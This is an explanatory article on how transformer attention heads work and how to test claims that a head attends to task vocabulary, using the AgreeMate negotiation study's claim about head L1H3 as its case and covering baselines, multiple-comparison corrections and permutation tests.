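# Attention heads and task vocabulary in fine-tuned language models: what head-level attribution can and cannot show

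## Attention heads, fine-tuning and the negotiation-verb study

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every token, a head produces a row of attention weights, one for each token it can read. The weights are between 0 and 1, and each row adds up to 1. The rows for a whole text form the head's attention matrix.

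Researchers who want to know how a model arrives at its output often start with its attention matrices, because they are easy to plot over the words of a text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer for machine translation, already mentioned as a side benefit that attention might make models easier to interpret. Many of the model's attention heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence.

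The same method works on a model fine-tuned for a particular task. The researcher feeds it a text from the task, looks through the heads, and may find one that attends mostly to the task's characteristic words. Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024) did this in *AgreeMate* with language models that haggle over second-hand goods. They reported an early-layer head that attends to negotiation verbs and hardly at all to other verbs, and argued that fine-tuning had not affected it. Judging such a claim requires knowing what a head computes and which stages of training could have shaped it.

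### How an attention head works

Inside the model, each token has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, an entry in a lookup table, and passes up through the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. At any depth, the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

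Within a layer, the attention heads add their outputs first. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. Information can therefore pass from one word to another only through the heads.

When the current token is "4" in the sentence "Would you sell this to me for $4?", the head multiplies the residual stream at "4" by a matrix of learned weights, $W_Q$, to get a vector called the query. It multiplies the stream at every token up to and including "4" by a second matrix, $W_K$, to get one key per token, and by a third, $W_V$, to get one value per token. The head uses the query and keys only to compute the attention weights, and the content of its output comes from the values.

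For each token, the head takes the dot product of the query with that token's key, a single number, and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The division is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues explain that the dot product of two random vectors of length $d_k$ has variance $d_k$, so long vectors produce very large scores. They suspected that with such scores the next step passes almost no learning signal back.

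The next step, the softmax, turns scores into shares by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving out the other words, that "sell", "this" and "for" score 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are about 7.4, 1 and 2.7, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Because the weights are relative, adding another high-scoring word to the text lowers the share of "sell" even if its own score stays the same.

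The head then multiplies each value by its attention weight and sums the results. A fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, maps this sum to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at "4". In the original transformer, the stream had 512 entries, and each layer had eight heads using 64-entry vectors.

In a language model that generates text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. In the example, a head can attend from the price to "sell", but not from "sell" to the price. Because attention has a direction, a claim about what a head attends to is incomplete unless it names both the token the head attends from and the token it attends to.

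With one row of $X$ for the residual stream at each token, the whole computation fits in a line:

$$\mathrm{head}(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right) X\,W_V W_O$$

$M$ is the mask, with zeros for permitted tokens and minus infinity for later ones. The softmax term is the attention matrix, with a row for each reading token and a column for each token read. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step differently: they joined the results of all heads end to end and multiplied them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the outputs. This equivalence is why we can speak of a single head's output.

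The four weight matrices enter the formula only as two products. The QK matrix, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix, $W_V W_O$, determines what the head writes from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. Once the attention weight on a source token is fixed, the head's contribution from that token depends only on what the stream holds there, regardless of which token is attending to it. One could therefore record all the attention matrices in one run, hold them constant in a second run, and study the OV matrices alone.

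(Llama models, the family that AgreeMate used, depart from the plain formula in two details. They rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that distance affects the score as well as content, and groups of heads share their key and value weights. The split between looking and writing survives both.)

Researchers can inspect the QK side of a head far more easily than the OV side. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a proposal for transformers with readable internals, treats the attention pattern as already legible because anyone can plot it. It calls the OV side the "opaque half" because the value is a dense vector whose entries need not correspond to anything a person could name. A plot of attention weights shows only the QK side. A head can give a token a weight of 0.67 and still write very little from it, and researchers have argued for years over how far attention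 weights explain behaviour.

Even on the QK side, "attends to the word *sell*" is shorthand. The head reads the residual stream at the position of "sell", and from the second layer upwards that stream also contains whatever heads in earlier layers have moved there from preceding words. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of a stream's capacity is often set aside for information about other tokens.

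Heads are named by layer and head number, both counted from 0. L1H3 is head 3 in layer 1, which is the network's second layer.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A head's weights are learned in training, which usually has several stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the network to predict the next token over a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In instruction training, the developer trains the base model further on requests paired with good answers, and commonly on ratings of the model's own answers, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The result is an instruct model. Fine-tuning, in the narrower sense, is further training that a user does afterwards on a smaller collection of examples from the task at hand.

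Prompting adds instructions, a role or examples before the rest of the text, without changing the model's weights. It can still change the attention matrices, because the prompt's tokens take a share of the attention and the heads carry information from the prompt into the streams of later words.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs a great deal of memory. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original matrix $W$ frozen and learns a small change to add to it:

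$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BC$$

$B$ is tall and thin, $C$ is short and wide, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $C$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, a change of rank 32 takes 192,000 trainable numbers, about 2 percent of the matrix's nine million entries. Training can then change the matrix in at most 32 independent directions, but the changes in those directions can be large, so a small number of trained parameters does not guarantee a small effect.

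One more term needs care. Chatterjee and colleagues describe their method as attention probing: they inspect attention matrices for a pattern. In much of the literature on language models, "probing" means something else, namely training a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, for instance whether the current utterance is a counter-offer. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the property is recoverable from the vectors. Attention probing trains nothing and has no success rate. (AgreeMate also has a metric named "probing ratio", which is the share of turns in which an agent asks a question. It has no connection with either.)

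### Earlier attention pictures in negotiation research

Negotiation researchers had interpreted attention in this way before. For *CaSiNo* (2021), Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues collected 1,030 dialogues in which two people, playing campsite neighbours, divide up food, water and firewood. They trained a model to recognise persuasion strategies in single utterances. The model consisted of BERT, an older pretrained transformer, with a new single-head attention layer on top for each strategy.

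To see whether the model had learned something meaningful, Chawla and colleagues drew heatmaps for two utterances, picked at random from those containing two strategies. In one, a participant argues from the needs of others, in this case children who need more food, and the token "we" received the most attention for that strategy. The researchers took the heatmaps as a sign that the model focuses on the relevant parts, and added that using attention to retrieve the relevant phrase automatically would need further investigation.

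They had firmer evidence that the layers as a whole were useful. Without the task-specific attention, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 66.7 to 57.1. This comparison doesn't show which words accounted for the difference.

In *DIALOGRAPH*, Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) applied attention to a graph of the strategies, rather than the words, in each turn of a price negotiation. They interpreted the weight on a link as the influence of one strategy on a later one. They noticed that strategies used before the first price proposal had very little weight after it (0.01 on one link in their example).

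Both systems used attention layers built for negotiation and trained from scratch, so the layers' patterns could only have come from training on the task. AgreeMate examined heads that a general-purpose model already had, so the origin of their patterns is an open question.

### The AgreeMate study

AgreeMate was a project for a graduate course in natural language processing at the University of Maryland in autumn 2024. Most of it concerns how well language models bargain. Each agent receives a listing from the classified-ads site Craigslist and its own target price. In each of up to 15 turns, it picks an act from a list (such as offer, counter-price, insist or inquire) and writes a matching sentence. Chatterjee and colleagues compared 21 models in 52 combinations this way. The analysis of attention heads is a short subsection near the end.

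They fine-tuned the agents from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned Meta model with about three billion parameters. An earlier attempt with a one-billion-parameter model had failed because the model kept inserting its prompt and strategy into what it said to the other party. They trained three versions: a buyer, a seller and a generalist that can take either side.

They applied LoRA, with rank 32 and $\alpha$ of 16, to the query, key, value and output weights, so training could change both the QK and the OV side of any head but left the MLPs unchanged. They compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit the work onto rented GPUs. They also set lower learning rates for the lower layers, with the stated aim of preserving basic language ability there and letting the upper layers adapt to negotiation. L1H3 is in the second layer, so its learning rate was among the lowest.

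Chatterjee and colleagues say that they fine-tuned on Deal or No Deal, a corpus of over 12,000 dialogues in which two people split a set of books, hats and balls. The dialogues involve no money, buyers or sellers; a typical line, as Chawla and colleagues quote it, is "i want the ball and 2 books". Yet Chatterjee and colleagues describe training examples with a listing price, a target price and annotations of the speaker's reasoning, sorted into buyer and seller sets. They do not explain how they derived these examples from the corpus. If the model was trained on something like the original dialogues, the data would have contained few verbs of sale or payment, and fine-tuning would have provided little training signal to change how the heads process such verbs.

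It is also unclear how much the models learned. Validation loss settled at about 4.05. If that is the usual average per token, computed with natural logarithms, the perplexity is about 57, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 57 equally likely tokens. That seems high for simple dialogues, but it is hard to interpret without the loss before fine-tuning.

For the head analysis, Chatterjee and colleagues gave each model the same single text and inspected the attention matrices. The text is a listing for a Verizon car charger with two outputs and an LED light, followed by nine turns of haggling that the fine-tuned buyer and seller had generated. The buyer first asks whether the seller would sell it for $4. The seller suggests $10 or $11, and they arrive at $8 after going through $6, $9 and $7. The conversation is not entirely coherent. At one point the buyer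 offers "$8 for 7" and explains that this still leaves him a profit.

Their main finding is that L1H3 attends "in all the models" to verbs relating to negotiation, and especially to monetary transaction, but attends to other verbs weakly or not at all. They illustrate this with plots of selected attention weights, in which the negotiation verbs are strongly coloured and the other verbs are faint.

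They mention that a few other heads also appeared to attend to negotiation verbs, and describe one, head 14 in layer 2, which attends from amounts of money to the verb "sell" across several turns. In the charger dialogue, "sell" occurs only in the buyer's opening question, with "selling" in the seller's reply, so attention from a price near the end must span most of the conversation. For this head they did find a difference between models. It attended more strongly in the buyer than in the seller, though they do not say by how much.

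Unlike the sameness of L1H3, the difference in head 14 can show an effect of fine-tuning. Buyer and seller began from identical weights, so if they read exactly the same text, with no role instructions to set them apart, any difference in their attention must come from fine-tuning. But it may not reflect the buyer's role. Two training runs on different data will differ somewhere, and a researcher who looks through many heads is likely to find such a difference.

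### What the authors infer

Chatterjee and colleagues asked whether the models attend to their input in ways that indicate a semantic understanding of negotiation. From the behaviour of L1H3, they infer that the models do attend to the language of negotiation. In the introduction they promise to help explain how attention mechanisms contribute to bargaining behaviour, but in the conclusion they say only that the models are "on some level" attending to semantic relationships between tokens. The later wording is closer to the evidence, since no experiment in the study connects either head to an offer, a concession or a price.

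They also say that the pattern is the same in all the models, and infer that fine-tuning did not affect L1H3. The strength of that inference depends on which models "all" covers, which they do not specify. Their list of 21 has separate entries for each model as buyer and as seller, and for versions with and without chain-of-thought prompting (an instruction to reason before answering). The 21 entries seem to come from six sets of weights, three from untuned models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and three from the fine-tuned agents.

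If the negotiation-verb study compared the untuned 3B model with its fine-tuned versions, it made the right comparison, though only by eye and on one text. If it covered only the buyer, the seller and the generalist, it would have missed any change common to all three. If it also included the 8B and 70B models, the agreement would be hard to explain, because a head's number is only its place in the weight file, and there is no general reason for head 3 of layer 1 to do the same job in models of different sizes. "All" most naturally means the 3B models, perhaps including the untuned one. Comparing the weights and attention before and after fine-tuning would settle whether L1H3 already had its role before fine-tuning.

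Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the head to "the initial training combined with prompt engineering". For an instruct model, initial training covers both pretraining and instruction training, and the study cannot separate their effects because it did not include the base model. The prompt's role is even less clear, because they report no run without a prompt and do not say whether the head analysis included the bargaining instructions before the charger dialogue. They describe the input as the listing and the conversation. If the model read nothing else, prompt engineering cannot have directly contributed to the pattern they saw.

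The paper calls the work "not necessarily a comprehensive analysis", which is fair for a few paragraphs in a course project. The main thing missing is numbers. The paper gives no attention weight for any verb, no average for either group of verbs, and no count of the heads examined before these were chosen. For L1H3, it does not say which tokens are attending. A comparison of two uses of "give" in the charger dialogue would also have been worth reporting. The buyer says "I'll give it a try", and two turns of haggling later the seller uses the verb for a transaction, "I'll give you $8".

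## Measuring how strongly a head attends to a list of words

To test whether a head attends to negotiation verbs, a researcher compares the share of the head's attention that goes to those verbs with the share expected if the head treated them like other words. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured attention shares for parts of speech in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. For each head, they added up the attention that nouns received in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, divided it by the head's total attention, and did the same for 15 other tags. One head in layer 9 gave nouns 43 percent of its attention, compared with a mean of 21 percent across all heads. For 13 of the 16 tags, at least one head gave the tag more than double the mean share.

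The same sum works for a list of words. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the list and deciding what to compare the result with.

### Choosing words, tokens and reading positions

The researcher should fix the word list before looking at any attention weights. In the charger dialogue from AgreeMate, "sell", "offer" and "pay" are clearly negotiation verbs, but much of the haggling uses ordinary verbs, as in "I can do 7", "I'll meet you at $8", "I'll throw in a free screen protector" and "as low as I can go". "Give" has both a bargaining use and an ordinary one. "Charge", which appears in the listing, can be a verb of payment but here refers to electricity. Someone who has already seen the heat map could justify including or excluding each of the six ambiguous verbs ("do", "meet", "throw", "go", "give" and "charge"). That allows 64 different lists, and it is easy to choose one that fits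 the attention pattern without meaning to.

A safer list comes from a source independent of the model. One could take the verbs that are much more frequent in human bargaining dialogues than in general text, or ask two annotators to mark every verb that proposes, accepts or describes a transaction. The rules should cover inflected forms (sell, selling, sold), nouns such as "an offer", and verbs such as "give" that only sometimes concern a transaction. The control list of other verbs needs equally firm rules.

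The next step is to find each word's tokens. The tokenizer may split a rare verb such as "haggle" into pieces. Vig and Belinkov gave the word's tag to every piece in such cases. Long words then have more positions that can receive attention, so the baseline must also count pieces. Another option is to count only the last piece, which is the first position where the model has processed the whole word. Either rule is defensible if it is applied to both listed and unlisted words.

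The researcher must also choose the reading positions, meaning the tokens the head attends from. Vig and Belinkov used every token in a sentence. For bargaining, the tokens of a price or the last token before the model's reply might be more informative. This choice can change the result. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, sorted heads of a 124-million-parameter model by the position they mostly attended to, using the last token of each text as the reading position, then repeated the sorting at five reading positions. Of 23 heads that had seemed to attend to the current or the previous token, 18 kept their label at all five positions, and the other five changed at one or more.

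Heads that attend to the current token cause a further problem. Xu classified 30 heads in this model, and 14 were of this kind. At the word "sell", such a head attends to a negotiation verb, but it would attend to any other word in that position too. Excluding the listed verbs from the reading positions avoids this.

### The attention share

With these choices made, the share for one head is

$$S=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i\in R_x}\sum_{j} a_{ij}(x)\,\mathbf{1}[j\in L_x]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i\in R_x}\sum_{j} a_{ij}(x)}$$

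Here $a_{ij}(x)$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in text $x$, $R_x$ is the set of reading positions, and $L_x$ is the set of positions that hold listed words. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[j\in L_x]$ is 1 for a listed word and 0 otherwise. The sum over $j$ covers every token that $i$ can attend to, except any the researcher excludes. Vig and Belinkov's formula is the same, except that it uses a part-of-speech tag instead of the list and includes every token as a reading position.

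Take the invented sentence "I know you can sell it for $8", with a start-of-text marker in front. The reading position is "8", the only listed word is "sell", and the head's weights, also invented, are these:

| (start) | I | know | you | can | sell | it | for | $ | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The share for "sell" is 0.18. Vig and Belinkov would leave out the first token, because attention in GPT-2 seemed to go to it by default when nothing else was relevant. It received 57 percent of attention on average, and more than 97 percent in some heads. Without the first token, which is the start marker in this example, the remaining weights add up to 0.50, so the share for "sell" becomes 0.18/0.50, or 0.36.

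Excluding the first token makes it easier to compare heads that use this attention sink to different degrees, but it can also make a nearly idle head look specialised. Suppose a head puts 97 percent of its attention on the first token and 2 percent on "sell". After the exclusion, its share for "sell" is 0.67, although the actual weight is 0.02. It is best to report both numbers. The exclusion may matter less for L1H3 than for heads in later layers. Vig and Belinkov found that the initial layers of GPT-2 gave the first token little attention. Xu found no heads that mainly attend to it in the first two layers of any model tested, but did not test Llama-3.2-3B.

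One sentence is only one observation, so the formula pools many texts by adding up all the attention before dividing. Suppose that in a second text the head gives 0.90 to the first token and 0.09 to "pay". With the first token excluded, the share for that text is 0.09/0.10, or 0.90. The pooled share for both texts is (0.18 + 0.09)/(0.50 + 0.10), or 0.45, while the plain average of the two shares is 0.63. Pooling gives less weight to texts in which the head mostly attended to the first token, which seems reasonable. The plain average weights all texts equally. The separate values per text are also useful because they show whether a few dialogues account for the whole result.

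### What to compare the share with

Whether 0.36 is a large share depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is uniform attention, which gives every readable token the same weight. The researcher can also compare the attention to "sell" with the attention to other words at the same distance from the reading position, or to other verbs that are about as frequent.

To continue the example, suppose the researcher has run the head on many other bargaining texts and measured its attention from prices, leaving out the first token. On average, the head gives 0.24 to an unlisted word four tokens back, which is where "sell" stands. It gives 0.12 to an unlisted verb as common as "sell", and 0.30 to such a verb when it stands four tokens back. The ratios for the same weight on the same word then look like this:

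| Baseline | Expected share | Observed share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, all ten tokens | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Uniform, first token excluded | 0.11 | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| Other verbs of equal frequency | 0.12 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Unlisted words four tokens back | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Other verbs of equal frequency, four tokens back | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.2 |

Excluding the first token almost doubles the ratio, although the head is the same. The last two rows show that the head mostly attends four tokens back, somewhat more so when that token is a verb. This explains its apparent preference for bargaining words in the comparison with other verbs, except for a remaining factor of 1.2 that could be related to negotiation.

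Vig and Belinkov came across a real case of this when they measured how much of each head's attention connects grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Head 11 in layer 4 had the highest score in the model, 0.42, but its attention hardly varied with the text because it attended to the previous token. In their sentences, two neighbouring tokens have a 42 percent chance of being grammatically related, so the head's distance-matched ratio is 1. The chance is 7 percent for tokens five apart and 2 percent for tokens ten apart. Compared with those pairs, the same head would seem to favour grammatical relations by a factor of 6 or 21.

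This error is especially likely in bargaining text because its phrases are regular. The charger dialogue contains "offer you $6", "pay you $1" and, twice, "give you $8". If the tokenizer separates the dollar sign from the number, the verb is always three tokens before the number. A head that attended three tokens back from every price would give high weights to "offer", "pay" and "give". Nobody can tell whether L1H3 works this way without its reading positions. A fixed distance could not explain head 14 in layer 2, whose attention to "sell" spans several turns.

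The control verbs need to match the listed verbs in frequency. If the listed verbs are rarer in general text, a head that responds to unusual words would seem to respond to bargaining. And if a control verb occurs only twice in the test texts, its average is too noisy for a useful comparison.

### Comparing the head with other heads

These baselines compare words within one head, so they don't show whether that head differs from others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports an experiment that shows how much heads in the same layer can differ. Xu trained a model of 51 million parameters on simple children's stories mixed with a retrieval exercise, in which the model reads a secret codeword, then other material, and must then recall the codeword. In one training run, four heads in the first layer did most of the retrieval. Removing them lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while removing four other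 heads from the same layer made no difference.

Xu then measured attention over 200 texts, from the position where the model has to produce the codeword to the codeword's first occurrence. The four retrieval heads placed between 14 and 27 percent of their attention on that first occurrence, which was 42, 43, 76 and 95 times as much as they placed on the average other position. But the four control heads, which had no measurable part in the task, also attended to the codeword 7 to 14 times as much as they would have if their attention were uniform, and one of the remaining heads in the layer reached about 18 times.

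A head with ten times uniform attention would therefore have been ordinary in that layer. Xu's figures average about 0.195 for the retrieval heads and 0.040 for the controls. The retrieval heads attended to the codeword about five times as much as their neighbours did, a clear difference but far from 95. The controls' ratios may be high because a codeword probably stands out from a children's story, so any head that responds to content might give it some extra attention. In a dialogue about the price of a car charger, "sell" may stand out in the same way. The exact ratios will differ in a large model trained on ordinary text, but for L1H3 the researcher should at least report the same score for the other 23 heads in its layer.

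Xu also tried a baseline of 500 random positions for each model. The task was to complete a repeated pair: after "A B", some filler and another "A", the model should predict "B". In five models of up to a billion active parameters, 99 percent of the scores for random positions were below twice the uniform amount. In one of these models, Pythia 1B, about 33 of the 128 heads exceeded this limit in their attention to the correct position, but removing the 11 highest-scoring heads was enough to reduce accuracy on the task to zero. Scoring above the random baseline is evidence that a position matters to the head in some way, but many heads will do so.

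### Selecting from 672 heads

The number of heads matters because researchers usually find a head by searching. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, in 28 layers of 24, according to Meta's published code for both the base and instruct versions. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model built on the instruct version has the same layer and head counts.

Suppose that none of the model's 672 heads has any special relation to negotiation verbs, and that the researcher's test has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On average, about seven heads (672 × 0.01) would still pass. If the heads were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 99.9 percent. Chatterjee and colleagues set no threshold, so nobody can calculate how many of their heads to expect by chance. Still, the handful they report is about what a 1 percent test would produce in a model with no negotiation heads.

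The heads are not independent, because each layer of Llama-3.2-3B has only eight sets of key and value weights, each shared by three heads. In the usual implementation, L1H3 shares its keys with L1H4 and L1H5, so a distinctive key at "sell" could draw attention from all three. This dependence doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes several more likely to appear together. Three neighbouring heads with the same pattern are therefore weaker confirmation than three independent heads would be.

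The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false positive at or below 5 percent, each head's p-value must be no higher than 0.05/672, or about 0.000074. This holds whether or not the heads are independent. The count must include every test the researcher tried. Trying three word lists and two sets of reading positions, for example, would make 4,032 tests and lower the threshold to about 0.000012. Xu raises the same concern about trying many attention patterns, and suggests first narrowing down the heads by how much each head's output varies from text to text, a measure that doesn't use the task.

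### A permutation test with random word lists

To find out how often a score would occur by chance, the researcher can replace the negotiation verbs with random verbs and compute the score again. The steps are as follows:

1. For every head, record how much attention each verb in the texts receives from the reading positions.
2. Draw a random list with as many verbs as the real one, matching their frequency and their usual distance from the reading positions.
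3. Compute every head's attention share for the random list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often a random list scores at least as high as the real one.

The model processes the texts only once, because scoring a new list only requires summing different entries. If $b$ of $N$ random lists score at least as high as the real list, the p-value, the probability of a score this high by chance alone, is $(b+1)/(N+1)$. The random lists should contain only verbs, because if they included nouns and prepositions, a head that attends to verbs of every kind would get a low p-value.

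For one head chosen in advance, 999 random lists are enough, because they allow a p-value as low as 0.001. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 672 heads would take at least 13,439. The researcher can use fewer lists by saving only the highest score among all heads for each one. If L1H3's score on the real list is higher than 95 percent of these maxima, it is significant at the 5 percent level, even after correcting for the search across heads. This method also accounts for correlations between heads, because every random list is scored on the same set of heads. Some heads' scores vary more than others', so it helps to express each score in standard deviations from that head's average over the random lists.

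A single dialogue is too short for this test. The nine turns about the charger contain about a dozen different main verbs. Suppose the negotiation list consists of "sell", "offer", "pay" and "give". There are 495 ways to choose four verbs out of twelve, so a head that ranked the verbs at random would put those four at the top once in 495 times. Among 672 heads, one or two would do so by chance. This is only a rough guide, because real heads do not rank verbs at random. But it means that even a head that ranked every negotiation verb above every other verb would be weak evidence if it was found by searching the whole model on one dialogue.

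### Discovery texts and held-out texts

A researcher can also account for the search by finding the head on one set of texts and testing it on another. They can explore the first set freely. They then write down the head, the word list, the reading positions and the baseline before running the measurement once on the held-out set. Because this is a single test of a single head, an ordinary significance threshold of 5 or 1 percent is sufficient.

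The reported score should come from the held-out texts, because the score used to select a head is almost always too high. If all 672 scores were noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the highest would still be about three standard deviations above the mean, but the same head would probably score close to the mean on new texts.

The negotiation study had suitable texts available in the Craigslist corpus, which holds more than 6,000 dialogues between people and is where Chatterjee and colleagues got the 30 scenarios for their bargaining tests. The dialogues should be split by listing, since each listing has three scenarios that differ in the buyer's target price. A random split could put the same item, such as a charger, on both sides, along with the same phrases from its description.

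Researchers could also split the verbs, using some to find the head and others to test it. If a researcher finds L1H3 with "sell", "pay" and "offer", and the head also attends to "buy", "trade" and "accept" in new texts, this is much better evidence that it responds to a class of words than more examples of "sell" would be. A head that responds only to the three original tokens would pass a test on new texts containing them but fail on new verbs.

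Measuring every head of this model on many texts is feasible. In *RCSTAT*, Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) scored all 672 heads of Llama-3.2-3B on question-answering and meeting-summary datasets with up to 2,000 examples each. Their score compares how well the queries of a generated text match the prompt's keys with how well they match the generated text's own keys, using the raw scores from before the softmax. It does not involve word lists. For each head they plotted the median, the middle half and the extremes over all examples. A handful of heads had high scores on nearly every text, and most heads had low ones. A similar plot for negotiation verbs would show whether L1H3 is an exception or the top of a continuous range.

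Their results also show that the number of heads above a fixed threshold can depend heavily on the choice of text. The count was 130 in an example whose prompt contained the passage needed to answer a question, but only 12 in another where the passage was irrelevant. Xu's screen, though careful, may have the same problem, because it used a single fixed batch of texts. Xu lists this as a limitation and checked its effect only in part.

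### What a heat map of one dialogue can establish

A heat map of one dialogue is direct evidence that the pattern occurs in that dialogue. The weights are exact values that anyone with the same model and text can recompute. A single heat map would be enough to refute the claim that no head in the model ever gave much weight to "sell". Heat maps are also a good source of hypotheses, and Chatterjee and colleagues found two specific ones this way.

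A measurement on one text cannot establish a general pattern, because it doesn't show how much the attention weights vary between texts. The charger dialogue is also machine-written and partly incoherent, so a pattern found there might disappear or become stronger in human dialogues.

The heat map also can't show that the pattern is specific to negotiation verbs, because it covers only the words in the text, and a bargaining dialogue has few verbs from other fields for comparison. The head might attend just as strongly to verbs of motion in a travel story, or to place names in a news report. To look for such cases, Vig and Belinkov ran GPT-2 on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and ranked the sentences by the largest attention weight each head produced. One head in layer 10 attended from acronyms to the phrases they stand for, and others responded to place names or passive verbs. Most heads had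 several types of pattern. Running the same search for L1H3 on text unrelated to buying and selling would show what else the head attends to.

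## How a head in an early layer picks out a kind of word

L1H3 reads the residual stream after only one layer has added to it. At the word "sell", the stream contains the token's embedding, which is the same in every text, plus what the first layer's heads and MLP added. Those heads can bring in information about preceding words, but only from those words' embeddings.

A second-layer head can therefore easily respond to a word's identity, and it may also respond to a broad topic. If some first-layer heads spread their attention widely, the stream at "sell" will hold a rough average of the preceding words, and a dialogue full of prices has a different average from a recipe. A bargaining move is harder to recognise. To identify "I can do 7" in the charger dialogue as a counter-offer, a model has to combine the 7 with the seller's earlier $9 and with the fact that the buyer is speaking. The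 first MLP can combine facts that the heads have brought to the same token, so one layer might be enough to recognise counter-offers crudely, but it is unlikely to be enough to recognise them fully.

### What the first layer can add

Words with two meanings can help show what early layers add. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) gave the Pythia models, a family of open research models, sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured each head's attention from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads in the first layer attended strongly to that word. Some did so even when "kind of" came between the two words, or when a verb settled the meaning. The representation of "lamb" that a second-layer head in this model receives could therefore already contain some information about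 "marinated".

In the smallest version, with 14 million parameters, one head gave the settling word 0.76 of its attention on average. But with extra words inserted, in phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", which showed that it had mostly been attending to the previous token.

Rivière and Trott left out ambiguous verbs because, in their sentences, the words that settle a verb's meaning come after it ("broke the promise"), and a causal model cannot use later words when it processes the verb. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, were less strict. They compared the vectors of an ambiguous word in two sentences, in Llama-3.2-3B and other models. In the first seven layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine distance (0 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.48, compared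 with 0.11 for a word in two sentences made of the same words in a different order.

Some of this distance, which looks like an early separation of meanings, must reflect different preceding words. One of the pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". At "bank", the model has processed only "The" in the first sentence and "I need to go to the" in the second, and neither settles the meaning. Scott and colleagues also swapped vectors between sentences. Swaps in early layers barely changed the predictions, while swaps in late layers changed them almost completely. That result is also hard to interpret, since one of the example pairs ("I went to the bank for money" and "for fishing") is identical up to "bank".

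*Trick or Neat* (2025) trained classifiers to decode ambiguity from a model's vectors. The classifiers failed at layer 0, where the vectors do not yet contain any context, but reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the last noun at layer 6 of Llama-3. L1H3 takes its input near the start of this range of layers.

A second-layer head can also look more sophisticated than it is. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small four-layer model into parts and studied what each part responds to. In the second layer, mostly in one head, they found a query part that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and a key part that responds to "it". Together these make the head attend from "is" back to "it", as in "it is unusual". The two parts also interacted strongly when the "it" was in an earlier sentence and unrelated to the verb, so the head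 was matching two kinds of word rather than detecting a grammatical construction. A head that matched prices with verbs of sale in the same way would produce heat maps much like those in AgreeMate.

Heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token also tend to be in early layers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found this using sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once.

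### Reading the matching rule from the weights

If the stream at a second-layer head is still close to the embeddings, a researcher can estimate which words the head matches without running any text. Let $E$ hold the embedding of every vocabulary item, one per row. Passing it through the QK matrix from both sides gives a score for every pair of tokens:

$$T=\frac{E\,W_QW_K^{\top}E^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

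The entry in row "8" and column "sell" is the score the head would give "sell" when reading from "8", if the stream held only embeddings. Elhage and colleagues introduced this method, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies it to models without MLPs, where it needs fewer approximations.

For L1H3, one would sort the row of a price token and check whether "sell", "pay" and "offer" rank near the top, ahead of other verbs. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because adding a constant to all of a row's scores doesn't change the softmax. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the table has about 17 billion entries, but one can compute single rows as needed. Unlike a heat map, a row covers every token in the vocabulary, so it also shows what else the head matches.

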